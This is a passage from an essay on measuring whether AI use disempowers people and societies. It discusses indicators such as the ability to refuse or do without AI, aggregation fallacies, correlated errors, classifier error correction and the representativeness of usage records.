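2. Noticing errors: what share of the AI's serious mistakes do people catch in time?
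3. Refusal: what does it cost people, in time, money or service, to turn the AI down?
4. Resuming the task: how long would people need to get it done as well as they did before, without the AI?

People who rely on AI have more control over the result when they can predict what the AI will do. A café owner who uses AI to order stock, for example, should be able to predict that it will order more ice and less soup in a heatwave. A fair test would use weeks when something changed, since anyone could predict an order that is always the same. The post on measuring disempowerment contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results. The second person may end up with a beautiful picture, but has had less control over what it would be.

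Someone could test whether she notices errors by planting a few, as in the tests of human overseers. One could be an order for 400 litres of milk instead of 40.

Counting the café owner's refusals would be as ambiguous as counting how often judges follow an AI's proposal. The consequences of refusing are more informative. At the benefits office, a claimant who turns down the agent might still reach a caseworker after a six-week wait, which is no worse than before. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, she has no one else to ask, even if the agent pays quickly.

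People can resume a task themselves or with someone else's help. The café owner could go back to phoning her suppliers or hire someone to do it, provided the suppliers still answered the phone. The acceptable delay depends on the task, since a café could manage for a few days but a ship near rocks could not. Whether someone has lost an ability also depends on what they could do before they used AI. The tenant with dyslexia couldn't answer her landlord's letters without AI, but she couldn't before either, so she has gained an ability that depends on AI without losing any.

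The ability to refuse an AI's advice and to take back control probably matters most. A patient can't always predict what a surgeon will recommend, or spot a mistake in it, but can refuse the operation or see another surgeon. A king who has to sign whatever his ministers write can't refuse, even if he knows exactly what they will write and notices every error.

Usage records are poor evidence of whether people could refuse an AI's choices or manage without it. Anthropic's autonomy scale, for example, measures how much Claude decides but not whether the user could have stopped it. A statistics office could combine such records with a survey of a sample of the same people. If 60 percent of adults let AI make a financial decision each month, but only 5 percent could neither refuse its choice without undue hardship nor manage without it, the 5 percent would be the better indicator of lost power.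 That share could also rise while overall use stayed at 60 percent, for example if banks closed their remaining branches.

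## Do individual losses add up to a societal one?

If the share of adults who can neither refuse an AI's financial choices nor manage without them rose from 5 to 10 percent, twice as many people would have lost some control over their own money. But the public's loss of influence over banks wouldn't necessarily double. Banks might behave as they did before, or the loss could be larger if the extra 5 percent included the customers whose complaints used to get fees lowered for everyone.

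### Reasoning from groups to individuals and back

Drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups can be misleading, an error known as the ecological fallacy. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compared immigration and illiteracy in the 1930 American census. Across nine regions, the correlation was −0.62, so regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals it was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Presumably they had settled in regions where most other people could read. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the regional figures that immigrants read better than other people.

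Grouping the same people into larger areas can also make a relationship look stronger. Robinson found a correlation between race and illiteracy of 0.20 among individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine regions.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose 30 percent of a town's adults let AI handle all their dealings with the council, and 30 percent have stopped voting. The two groups could be identical, overlap partly, or share no members. So even if turnout fell as AI use rose across many towns, that wouldn't show that the people using AI were the ones who had stopped voting.

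Usage records and skills tests carry the opposite risk of drawing mistaken conclusions about a society from data on individuals, which is called the atomistic fallacy. For example, a job applicant who polishes her application with AI may get more interviews than her rivals, but if all the applicants do the same, employers still have the same number of interviews to offer. The Claude users who delegated whole tasks and felt optimistic about finding a new job may each have been right about their own chances, but that doesn't mean a country of such users would find jobs more easily.

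Political influence can work in the same way. One resident who uses AI to write a detailed objection to a building plan may get the planning officer's attention. If 5,000 residents do so, the officer may stop reading objections. The residents would then have less influence together than before, even though each would be better at writing objections.

*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises epidemiologists for habitually assuming that associations found by comparing individuals are always closer to the truth than those found by comparing groups. It traces this habit to decades of warnings about the ecological fallacy. Comparing individuals can fail completely to reveal the effect of an exposure they all share. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot explains this with an argument from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. If everyone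 in a population had smoked the same amount, smoking could not explain why one person got lung cancer and another did not. To see the effect of smoking, a researcher would have to compare that population with one that smoked less.

If everyone in an office used the same AI for the same work, and it weakened everyone's judgment equally, comparing heavy and light users would not detect the effect because there would be no light users. Comparing the office with one that had not yet adopted the AI might reveal it, but the two offices could differ in many other ways. The best study would probably make both comparisons by testing individual workers in many offices that introduced AI at different times.

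A signal can also predict individual outcomes poorly and still be useful for a population. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot cites, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers don't die of it. Yet 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. The fact that most people who delegate heavily will be fine is therefore not a decisive objection to counting delegation.

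### Changes in what people use AI for

The simplest indicator combines the rates in different groups, weighted by size:

indicator = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

The indicator is the sum of r × s over all kinds of conversation, where r is the share of one kind that contains a worrying signal and s is that kind's share of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues found rates close to 1 percent for technical conversations and 8 percent for personal ones. At those rates, if personal conversations make up 10 percent of the total and technical ones make up the rest, the indicator is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 percent. If personal conversations make up 20 percent, it is 2.4 percent. This rise of about 40 percent is a composition effect, because the mix of conversations has changed but neither rate has.

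In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate composition effects from changes in the rates themselves. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write out her formula, which has two parts:

composition effect = sum of (average rate × change in share)

rate effect = sum of (average share × change in rate)

Each average is the midpoint between the old and new values, and each sum runs over all the groups. Suppose that personal conversations grew from 10 to 20 percent of all conversations and the rate among them also rose from 8 to 10 percent, while the rate among the others stayed at 1 percent. The indicator would rise by 1.1 points, from 1.7 to 2.8 percent. The composition effect is 9 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.8 points, and the rate effect is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 points. Nearly three quarters of the increase therefore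 came from the change in what people talked about.

Only the total composition effect of 0.8 points has a clear meaning, because one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, warn against dividing such an effect between groups, which here would attribute 0.9 points to personal conversations and −0.1 to technical ones.

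The method suits AI companies because it needs only the rate and share of each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can use it without individual records, which helps when privacy is a concern. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose within high-risk subjects during 2025, and monthly shares and rates would show how much of the overall rise this explains. The answer would depend on how finely they divided the subjects. If people who had asked Claude about birthday presents began asking it about divorce, a single category for relationships would make this change of topic look like a rate effect.

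A composition effect, where the overall rate of a warning sign changes because the mix of conversations has changed, may still be a real warning. The share of personal conversations could double because people bring more of their lives to the AI, or because programmers have left for another tool.

| | Technical conversations | Personal conversations | Worrying conversations | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
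| At the start | 900 | 100 | 17 | 1.7% |
| People ask more personal questions | 900 | 225 | 27 | 2.4% |
| Programmers leave | 400 | 100 | 12 | 2.4% |

Kitagawa's formula gives the same composition effect of 0.7 points in both cases, but the number of worrying conversations rises by more than half in one and falls by almost a third in the other. Readers could tell the two cases apart if the company also published the number of worrying conversations per thousand adults in the country.

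### Whose delegation should count most

Weighting every conversation equally treats ten worrying conversations with one person the same as one each with ten people, which is not obviously right. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated instances to compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs may end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs instead of their values. Counting people instead of conversations ignores repetition, so someone who asks AI about everything counts the same as someone who had one worrying conversation.

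The larger problem is that some people's decisions affect many others. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 adults, 30,000 each spend five minutes a day letting AI plan their own dinner, and 20 officials each spend six hours a day letting it decide the city's housing policy. The officials account for only about 5% of the time the city spends delegating to AI, but their decisions affect housing for the whole city.

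| How to weight the delegation | Officials' share |
|---|---|
| Each delegating person equally | 0.07% |
| By hours | 4.6% |
| By the number of people affected each day | 77% |
| The same, with housing counting 100 times as much as dinner | 99.7% |

By the first measure, the officials could hand over the entire housing policy without visibly changing the indicator. By the last, the whole city could stop cooking for itself without visibly changing it either. I made up the factor of 100, and any real office would have to make one up too. The grades that Shao and colleagues gave to tasks, from "ephemeral" to "high stakes", would help to rank decisions, but not to determine how many dinners should count as much as one housing policy.

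Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write political speeches. The House has only 650 members, so their use would barely affect an average over millions of users.

Weighting by consequence seems right for officials, but applying it to everyone would be a mistake, because the indicator would then mostly measure how powerful people use AI. It could improve because ministers had gone back to human advisers, even while most citizens were losing the ability to judge what ministers did. Votes count equally, and there is a good case for counting people equally when they decide how to vote, whether to complain or whether to join a union. Two indicators, one for these decisions and one for officials' decisions, would be more informative than a single average, and both could leave out trivial decisions such as what to have for dinner.

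A warning system could focus on the few people with a serious problem or the many with a slight one. Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand births, but they had 78 percent of the babies and therefore about half of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for only 13 percent of the cases.

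Slight dependence on AI among many people could distort more votes than heavy dependence among a few. Suppose 1,000 people rely on AI so heavily that each has a 20 percent chance of casting a vote they would reject on reflection, while a million people rely on it slightly and each have a 0.1 percent chance. The first group would cast about 200 such votes and the second about 1,000, so a count of severe cases would miss five sixths of them. Nobody knows the real probabilities. If the chance in the second group were 0.01 percent, that group would cast only about 100 such votes, and the severe cases would matter more.

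Mild cases are also harder to count, because a rating error of one level can turn no problem into a mild one. Still, Rose's argument is a good reason to publish the mild ratings along with the severe ones. If most of the harm came from mild cases, changing an assistant's default behavior would reduce it more than offering help to the heaviest users.

### When people make the same mistakes

So far we have treated the societal loss as a weighted sum of individual losses, though the weights are hard to choose. But a sum doesn't capture whether people make similar mistakes.

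A large group can make good judgments even if its members don't, because one person's error tends to cancel another's. Suppose voters are estimating what a new tax would cost, and each person's error has a standard deviation of σ. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of the average of n people's estimates is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same. The square root gives the typical error of the average, which the table shows as a percentage of one person's typical error.

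| Number of people | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

If voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their judgments still leaves about 32 percent of the typical individual error, however many voters there are. The average of a million such voters would be no more accurate than the average of ten voters whose errors were independent.

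If many people used the same AI, it could make each of them more accurate while raising the correlation between their errors. Suppose it halved everyone's errors but raised the correlation from 0 to 0.1. Every voter would do better on a test, but the error in the average of a million voters' estimates would grow from 0.1 percent to 16 percent of one person's original error. In practice, voters' errors are already correlated, because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. If the correlation had started at 0.2 and AI raised it to 0.4 while halving individual errors, the error in the average would fall from 45 percent to 32 percent. So whether AI makes the average more or less accurate depends on how independent people's errors were before.

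The loss is clearer when people depend on others to judge differently. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same AI to screen applications, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared AI, the same mistake can shut an applicant out of all ten jobs. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews research on this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, including evidence that systems relying on the same model can make systematically correlated errors.

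Most of the evidence on whether AI makes people themselves more alike comes from writing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two studies comparing texts that people wrote with and without AI. The researchers converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how close the texts were to one another. In 19 of 28 tests, texts written with AI were significantly more similar to one another than texts by people working alone. Because the tests apply different measures to the same texts, they show that the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring similarity, but they don't amount to 19 independent confirmations.

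The participants' own work made the texts considerably more varied. The AI's first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the versions people submitted. When people edited their short stories, they varied the wording, but the narrative structure and style stayed more alike. In the second study, which set a more constrained task, changing the incentives made texts written with AI more diverse on six of seven measures.

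This is encouraging for people who want to use individual signals, because usage records can partly show whether someone edits an AI's draft. If people accepted a larger share of drafts unchanged, a society's writing would probably become more uniform, but we could only be sure by comparing different people's texts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes this point about essays, which can get better and more alike at the same time, so a teacher who graded only their quality would miss the growing similarity.

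*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI led people to write stories that readers judged more creative, but that were also more similar to each other. However, similar stories are not a loss of political influence.

*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises two other findings that are closer to the concern about disempowerment. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with a model configured to favour one side of a debate shifted both the arguments people made and the opinions they reported afterwards. If millions of people used such a model, their opinions could move together in a direction its developer had chosen, even if none of them depended on it heavily.

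However, *Technohybridism* also notes that studies like these usually cover a single session or a limited sample. They don't show how alike people's political judgments would become over several years, so there is no good value of ρ for the formula. The number of assistants in wide use would also matter. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, whereas several assistants may expose them to a wider range. An assistant's market share can show that everyone else is getting the same advice, which a chat record can't.

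### Who acts first

Strikes and protests are among the ways people influence institutions. They depend on more than how many people are unhappy, because many people join only after others have. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

His best-known example can be applied to a warehouse where 100 workers are thinking of going on strike. One worker has a threshold of 0 and will strike alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is on strike, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first worker walks out, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike.

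Now suppose the worker with a threshold of 1 asks an AI for advice, and it tells her to wait until two people have walked out, which raises her threshold to 2. The first worker walks out and nobody follows. The average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey would find practically no change in how willing the workforce was to strike.

The example is deliberately fragile because it requires everyone to follow their threshold exactly, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They made each person's decision probabilistic, so that people occasionally joined early or held back. A small amount of this randomness made the collective result much more predictable, because someone was likely to join early where a gap in thresholds would otherwise have stopped the spread. Real workers are impulsive, so one cautious colleague probably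 wouldn't stop the others.

A change that affected everyone could be more serious. If all 100 workers asked the same AI and it told each of them to wait until half the others were out, every threshold would be 50. The average would hardly change, but the strike would no longer have the few unusually bold workers it needed, and nobody would be willing to start. Randomness would not help much. At one of the levels of randomness that Macy and Evtushenko use, a worker with a threshold of 50 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance at each step of walking out first.

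This is speculative, since nobody appears to have measured whether AI advice changes thresholds for collective action. AI might equally help a strike by letting workers learn how many colleagues feel the same way. But the model shows why an average could be the wrong statistic. Researchers who ask people how many others would have to refuse before they did should publish the full spread of answers, especially the share who would go first.

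Workers' actions are also an unreliable guide to their wishes. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so each person will act only after someone else does. They all badly want to act, but nobody starts. From the outside, they would look like a contented workforce. Interpreting an institutional indicator such as the number of strikes therefore requires evidence about individuals.

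### How many people need to keep a skill

A society can also lose much less than its members do. Most people can't set a broken bone or repair a power line, and it does them little harm as long as enough other people can. If 60 percent of a country's bookkeepers forgot how to reconcile accounts by hand, the remaining 40 percent might be plenty.

Suppose the benefits office has 100 caseworkers who can all settle claims without AI, and needs 30 of them to get urgent payments out if the AI fails. Four retire each year, and their replacements use AI from their first day and never learn to do the job without it. After 17 years the office still has 32 people with the skill, enough to get through a failure, but a year later it has 28, two fewer than it needs.

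If the office held a yearly drill with the AI switched off, it would pass 17 times and then fail. Testing each caseworker would reveal the decline within the first few years, so in this case individual tests would give an earlier warning than testing the office as a whole.

But the same test would make the early years look worse than they were. After ten years the share of skilled caseworkers would have fallen by 40 percentage points, but the office could still do all its work. It is more useful to track how many skilled caseworkers the office has beyond the 30 it needs, and how soon they will leave. An office that had hired most of its staff in the same few years could lose half of them almost at once. National totals could also be misleading, since a surplus of skilled caseworkers in one city wouldn't help claimants in another if those caseworkers couldn't access the files.

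The reserve of skilled caseworkers matters even if the AI never fails. An office that can still settle claims itself can threaten to leave its supplier if the price rises or the AI starts refusing valid claims. Once it has too few skilled people, that threat isn't credible, and the office may not be able to do much for claimants who persuade it that the AI is treating them unfairly. The office could train new caseworkers, but it would need to start while it still had people who knew the work well enough to teach it.

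## Can usage records represent a whole population?

A benefits office can count how many of its caseworkers still have a skill because it has a list of its staff. AI companies mostly publish figures about conversations, and turning these into figures about people requires assumptions that are easy to overlook.

Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of conversations. Suppose every user has 500 conversations a year. If the severe ones fell at random, the share of users with at least one in a year would be

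1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.32,

or about 32 percent. But if they all fell among the same 1 percent of users, those people would have about 38 each and everyone else would have none. A random sample of conversations would look the same in both cases, however large it was.

If nearly a third of users were occasionally affected, it would make sense to change how the assistant behaves with everyone, but if a small group were affected every week or two, those people would need help. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them is likely to bring it up more than once.

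To find out whether severe cases are concentrated among a few users, a company has to link conversations by the same person. Anthropic has already done this for about 9,700 people who answered a survey, using up to 20 sessions each. If all of them had 20 sessions and severe cases fell at random, only about one person would have two or more. If the cases all fell among 1 percent of the people, about 44 would. A company could therefore distinguish these patterns with fewer than 200,000 linked sessions, which it can't do with 1.5 million unlinked conversations.

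Linked records can also mislead, because the AI model that rates the conversations may repeat a mistake about the same person many times. It could rate a novelist who spends a year using AI to write a thriller about a man under surveillance as one of the most severe cases in the country. Researchers would have to ask the novelist to discover the mistake, which they can do only if the people in the sample have agreed to be contacted.

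A random sample of conversations also overrepresents heavy users. If 90 people have 100 conversations a year each and 10 people have 2,000 each, those 10 people produce 69 percent of the total. This weighting is sometimes appropriate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Counting views makes sense there because a post that nobody sees does little harm. For societal disempowerment, the main figure should count people, because it is people who vote, strike and complain.

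### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Some of the conversations that a classifier flags are false alarms, and it misses some real cases. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

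Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The observed rate includes both the real cases that the classifier catches and its false alarms. Writing that sum as an equation and solving it for the true rate gives the formula.

Nobody has published the sensitivity and specificity of the severe ratings, so the values here are illustrative. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.95 percent, an observed rate of 0.076 percent implies a true rate of about 0.029 percent, or about 289 real cases in a million conversations. The classifier would catch 260 of them. It would also wrongly flag one in 2,000 harmless conversations, adding 500 false alarms, so about two thirds of its 760 flags would be wrong.

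| Assumed specificity | True rate if the observed rate is 0.076% and sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.084% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% |
| 99.95% | 0.029% |
| 99.93% | 0.007% |
| 99.9% | Impossible (below zero) |

The last row is impossible because a specificity of 99.9 percent would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, more than the 760 flags observed. Specificity must therefore be at least about 99.92 percent, but the true rate could be almost anywhere from zero to slightly above the published figure. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99.95 percent, lowering sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent would raise the estimate only from 0.029 to 0.037 percent.

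The first screening makes a specificity of 99.95 percent easier to reach, because only the 110,233 conversations that passed it could become false alarms. Even if the second model wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of those, the whole process would still have a specificity of 99.95 percent. If someone read about 440 harmless conversations that had passed the screening and found no false alarms, that would be reasonable evidence that the specificity was at least this high.

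The existing check can't provide this evidence. The 50 conversations that a person labelled were all in English, had all received a thumbs up or down from users, and were chosen to overrepresent severe cases. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured in one sample can be used to correct other data only if they also hold there. A classifier that does well on English conversations with feedback might do worse on ordinary conversations in Hindi.

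Checking a measure against only a few people also leaves a lot of uncertainty. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated rate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data hardly constrain the true rate.

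A classifier with low sensitivity has the opposite fault of missing real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of certain defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge reported a defect in one case out of ten, the true rate could be between 29 and 56 percent, and a report of no defects would be almost no evidence that there were none. Sharma and colleagues' finding of no actualized distortion of value judgments is similarly uninformative, because they had no confirmed examples on which to test that classifier.

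These errors affect trends as well as levels. Suppose the observed rate doubled from 0.076 to 0.152 percent while the illustrative error rates stayed the same. The true rate would have risen almost fourfold, from 0.029 to 0.113 percent, because false alarms add about the same amount to both observed rates. But if the company changed its classifier and specificity fell from 99.95 to 99.9 percent, the observed rate would rise from 0.076 to 0.126 percent even if users' behavior stayed the same.

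Changing the assistant's model can also make a classifier's measured error rates unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse a judge's error rates for several models only if the judge makes the same mistakes about all of them. If a new version of Claude wrote more warmly, for example, the classifier might wrongly flag more conversations as showing attachment. Pinterest measures its classifier's errors on random subsets of the samples it uses for its estimates, and an AI company could do the same whenever it changed the assistant or the classifier.

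Even a nearly perfect classifier can find only what is in the record. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 police reports of crashes in Texas for mentions of a pregnant person. A keyword search found 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed. Judged against human readers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity that rounded to 1.

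The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, with a 95 percent interval of 5,306 to 5,577. But in any year, the reports mentioned at most 3.09 percent of the pregnant drivers expected to have crashed based on birth statistics. Officers were far more likely to note a pregnancy when the driver was injured. Similarly, people probably tell an assistant about their dependence mainly when it is causing them trouble, so a better classifier wouldn't find dependent people who feel fine.

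### Who is missing

In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 65 percent of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week. ChatGPT reached 43 percent of adults, Google's Gemini 38 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 9 percent. Even complete usage records from Anthropic would therefore leave out most people who use AI, as well as everyone who doesn't.

The companies couldn't fix this by adding up their user counts, because many people use more than one product. The weekly shares of all the products in the survey add up to 139 percent of adults, though only 65 percent used any, because 41 percent use at least two. Someone who asks Claude about work and ChatGPT about a divorce would be counted as two people, and each company's records would show only part of that person's use.

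It is tempting to think that tens of millions of users must be enough to get a roughly correct answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they may not be. The difference between the average in a dataset and the average in the population is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is how much people vary. The important term is ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the quantity measured. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and gets closer as the population grows. In other data, ρ can stay the same however large the population is, so a sample that would be adequate for a town can be badly wrong for a country.

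Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 using a survey from before the 2016 American election, in which Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely than others to report their preference. Even with a bias that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error would be tiny, so the result would look much more reliable than it was. Meng warns that larger datasets make this false confidence worse.

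The bias in one company's usage records could easily be larger. Suppose 20 percent of Claude users let an AI make a financial decision each month, compared with 10 percent of all other adults, so that the national figure is 10.9 percent. An estimate based on the records of every Claude user in America would be 20 percent. Asking 12 randomly chosen adults would typically give an estimate about as accurate.

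Two large surveys also misrepresented the US population during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021). A conventional poll of about 1,000 people was much less biased.

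*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's team, argues that Meng's measure does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. This favours usage records, because a warning depends more on change than on level. If the records were nine points too high every year, they would still show a five-point rise correctly.

However, the error is unlikely to stay constant as AI spreads. Weekly use among American adults rose from 52 percent in early 2025 to 65 percent in May 2026. Suppose 20 percent of the original users were dependent on AI, but only 5 percent of the newcomers were. The rate among users would fall from 20 to 17 percent, even though nobody had become less dependent and the number of dependent people had risen.

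People who stop using a product cause a similar problem. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51 percent of users had abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly. A company's records would end the same way for someone who switched to Gemini, someone who noticed they were becoming dependent and quit, and someone who died.

It is even harder for usage records to represent people affected by AI agents that run without users. When a benefits office leaves cases to an agent, for example, the claimants don't appear in the provider's records as users.

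### Reweighting the users

Statisticians can correct some of this bias by post-stratification. They divide people into groups, measure each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of the population. The shares have to come from a source that includes people who don't use the product.

Two recent surveys could provide them: Rainie and Anderson's and the first Anthropic Public Record. For the Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. About 6 percent used AI every day for both work and personal life. These heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and college-educated.

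Suppose a company's records cover 40 heavy users for every 60 lighter ones and show how many let AI make a financial decision in a month.

| Group | Share of company's users | Share of population | Let AI decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day, for work and personal life | 40% | 6% | 30% |
| Lighter users | 60% | 59% | 10% |
| No use in the past week | 0% | 35% | 0% (assumed) |
| **Overall, company's users** | | | **18%** |
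| **Overall, reweighted** | | | **7.7%** |

The company's figures are invented, and the population shares are rough because they combine two surveys taken half a year apart. The example still shows how much reweighting could matter, since the raw figure is more than twice the reweighted one. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who use AI less or not at all.

Reweighting assumes that the people in each group of the company's users resemble the people in the same group elsewhere. If lighter users of other products let AI decide 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the national figure would be closer to 11 percent than 7.7, and no one could detect the mistake from the company's records. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the usual calculation of how much information a weighted sample contains accounts for uneven weights but not for selection bias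 that remains after weighting, so it wouldn't expose the mistake either.

The zero for non-users is also an assumption. Some people counted as non-users use AI once a month, and others may have entrusted their money to a bank that uses it. A company also often doesn't know which group a user belongs to. It can see how often someone logs in to its own product, but not how often they use a rival's, and Anthropic can't be sure of people's jobs from the tasks they bring.

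The surveys themselves may be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Online surveys such as the Public Record also miss people without internet access, who are presumably the least likely to use AI. Weighting by age and education can't fully correct for their absence.

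Still, a population survey can measure some things directly that usage records can't. Anthropic asked Americans how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a quarter expected significant disruption, including roughly a fifth of the 56 percent who worried about people becoming mentally dependent on AI and roughly a third of the 44 percent who didn't. The people who depended most on AI seem to have been less worried about dependence, so a survey measuring only worry would have missed many of them.

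### Google Flu Trends

Public health has already had one prominent failure with this kind of data. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from Google searches. Its developers built it to predict the official Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and those figures arrived about two weeks late. As with AI usage records, the hope was that a company's data would show a change before official statistics did.

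Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu outbreak, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Google revised the method, but it then began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the proportion of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. According to Lazer, its estimate was 130 percent too high at that winter's peak.

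The old relationship between searches and illness broke down partly because both the searchers and the search engine changed, which could happen without anyone making a mistake. Frightening news can make healthy people search for flu symptoms. Google also kept altering its product, for example by suggesting related searches, which could increase flu searches even if no more people had flu.

AI assistants change faster than search engines did, and these changes can affect usage records. Directive conversations on Claude.ai fell after August 2025, and Anthropic thinks new features may have encouraged the drop. If an assistant began every answer about money with "Would you like me to decide?", the number of recorded decision handoffs could double within a week. Some of this increase would be real, because the question would have changed what people did. But if the assistant had previously made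 the same choices without asking, much of the increase would come only from a change in what was recorded.

Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures, and regularly recalibrating it, predicted flu substantially better than either source alone. This is encouraging for people who want to use AI records, but it depended on the CDC publishing official figures every few weeks, which showed how far off the search data had been. There are no official figures on how many people can no longer refuse an AI's advice, so usage records could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

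The CDC's figures rely partly on sentinel surveillance, in which a fixed set of sites reports the same thing in the same way over a long period. A sentinel clinic might report each week how many of its patients have a fever and a cough. The clinic sees very few of the country's patients, but it knows how many it sees, and it doesn't change its services to attract more people with coughs.

A country could choose sentinel sites for AI in the same way, such as 50 schools, 50 benefits offices and 200 small firms. Each site could report every year which decisions AI made, who could overrule it and how many staff had passed a test of doing the work without AI. A benefits office that replaced its caseworkers with an AI agent would stay in the sample, but it might disappear from records based on users' chats.

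Sentinel sites have their own selection problem, because an office that volunteers to report on its use of AI is probably better run than one that refuses. They also cover too few people to count rare cases. If a fifth of the firms closed or dropped out, their replacements might differ from the firms that left. But the sites would change much less than an AI company's users do, so they are better for detecting a slow trend.

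### What outsiders can check

Most of the people who could judge whether usage records are representative can't see them. Companies have good reasons to restrict access, since the records include details of users' illnesses, affairs and business secrets. Anthropic's usual compromise is to publish only aggregates. A researcher writes a question for Claude to answer about every conversation, and sees only the categories the answers fall into and the percentage of conversations in each.

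In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use this system: Stanford's SALT Lab, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people break its rules, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data.

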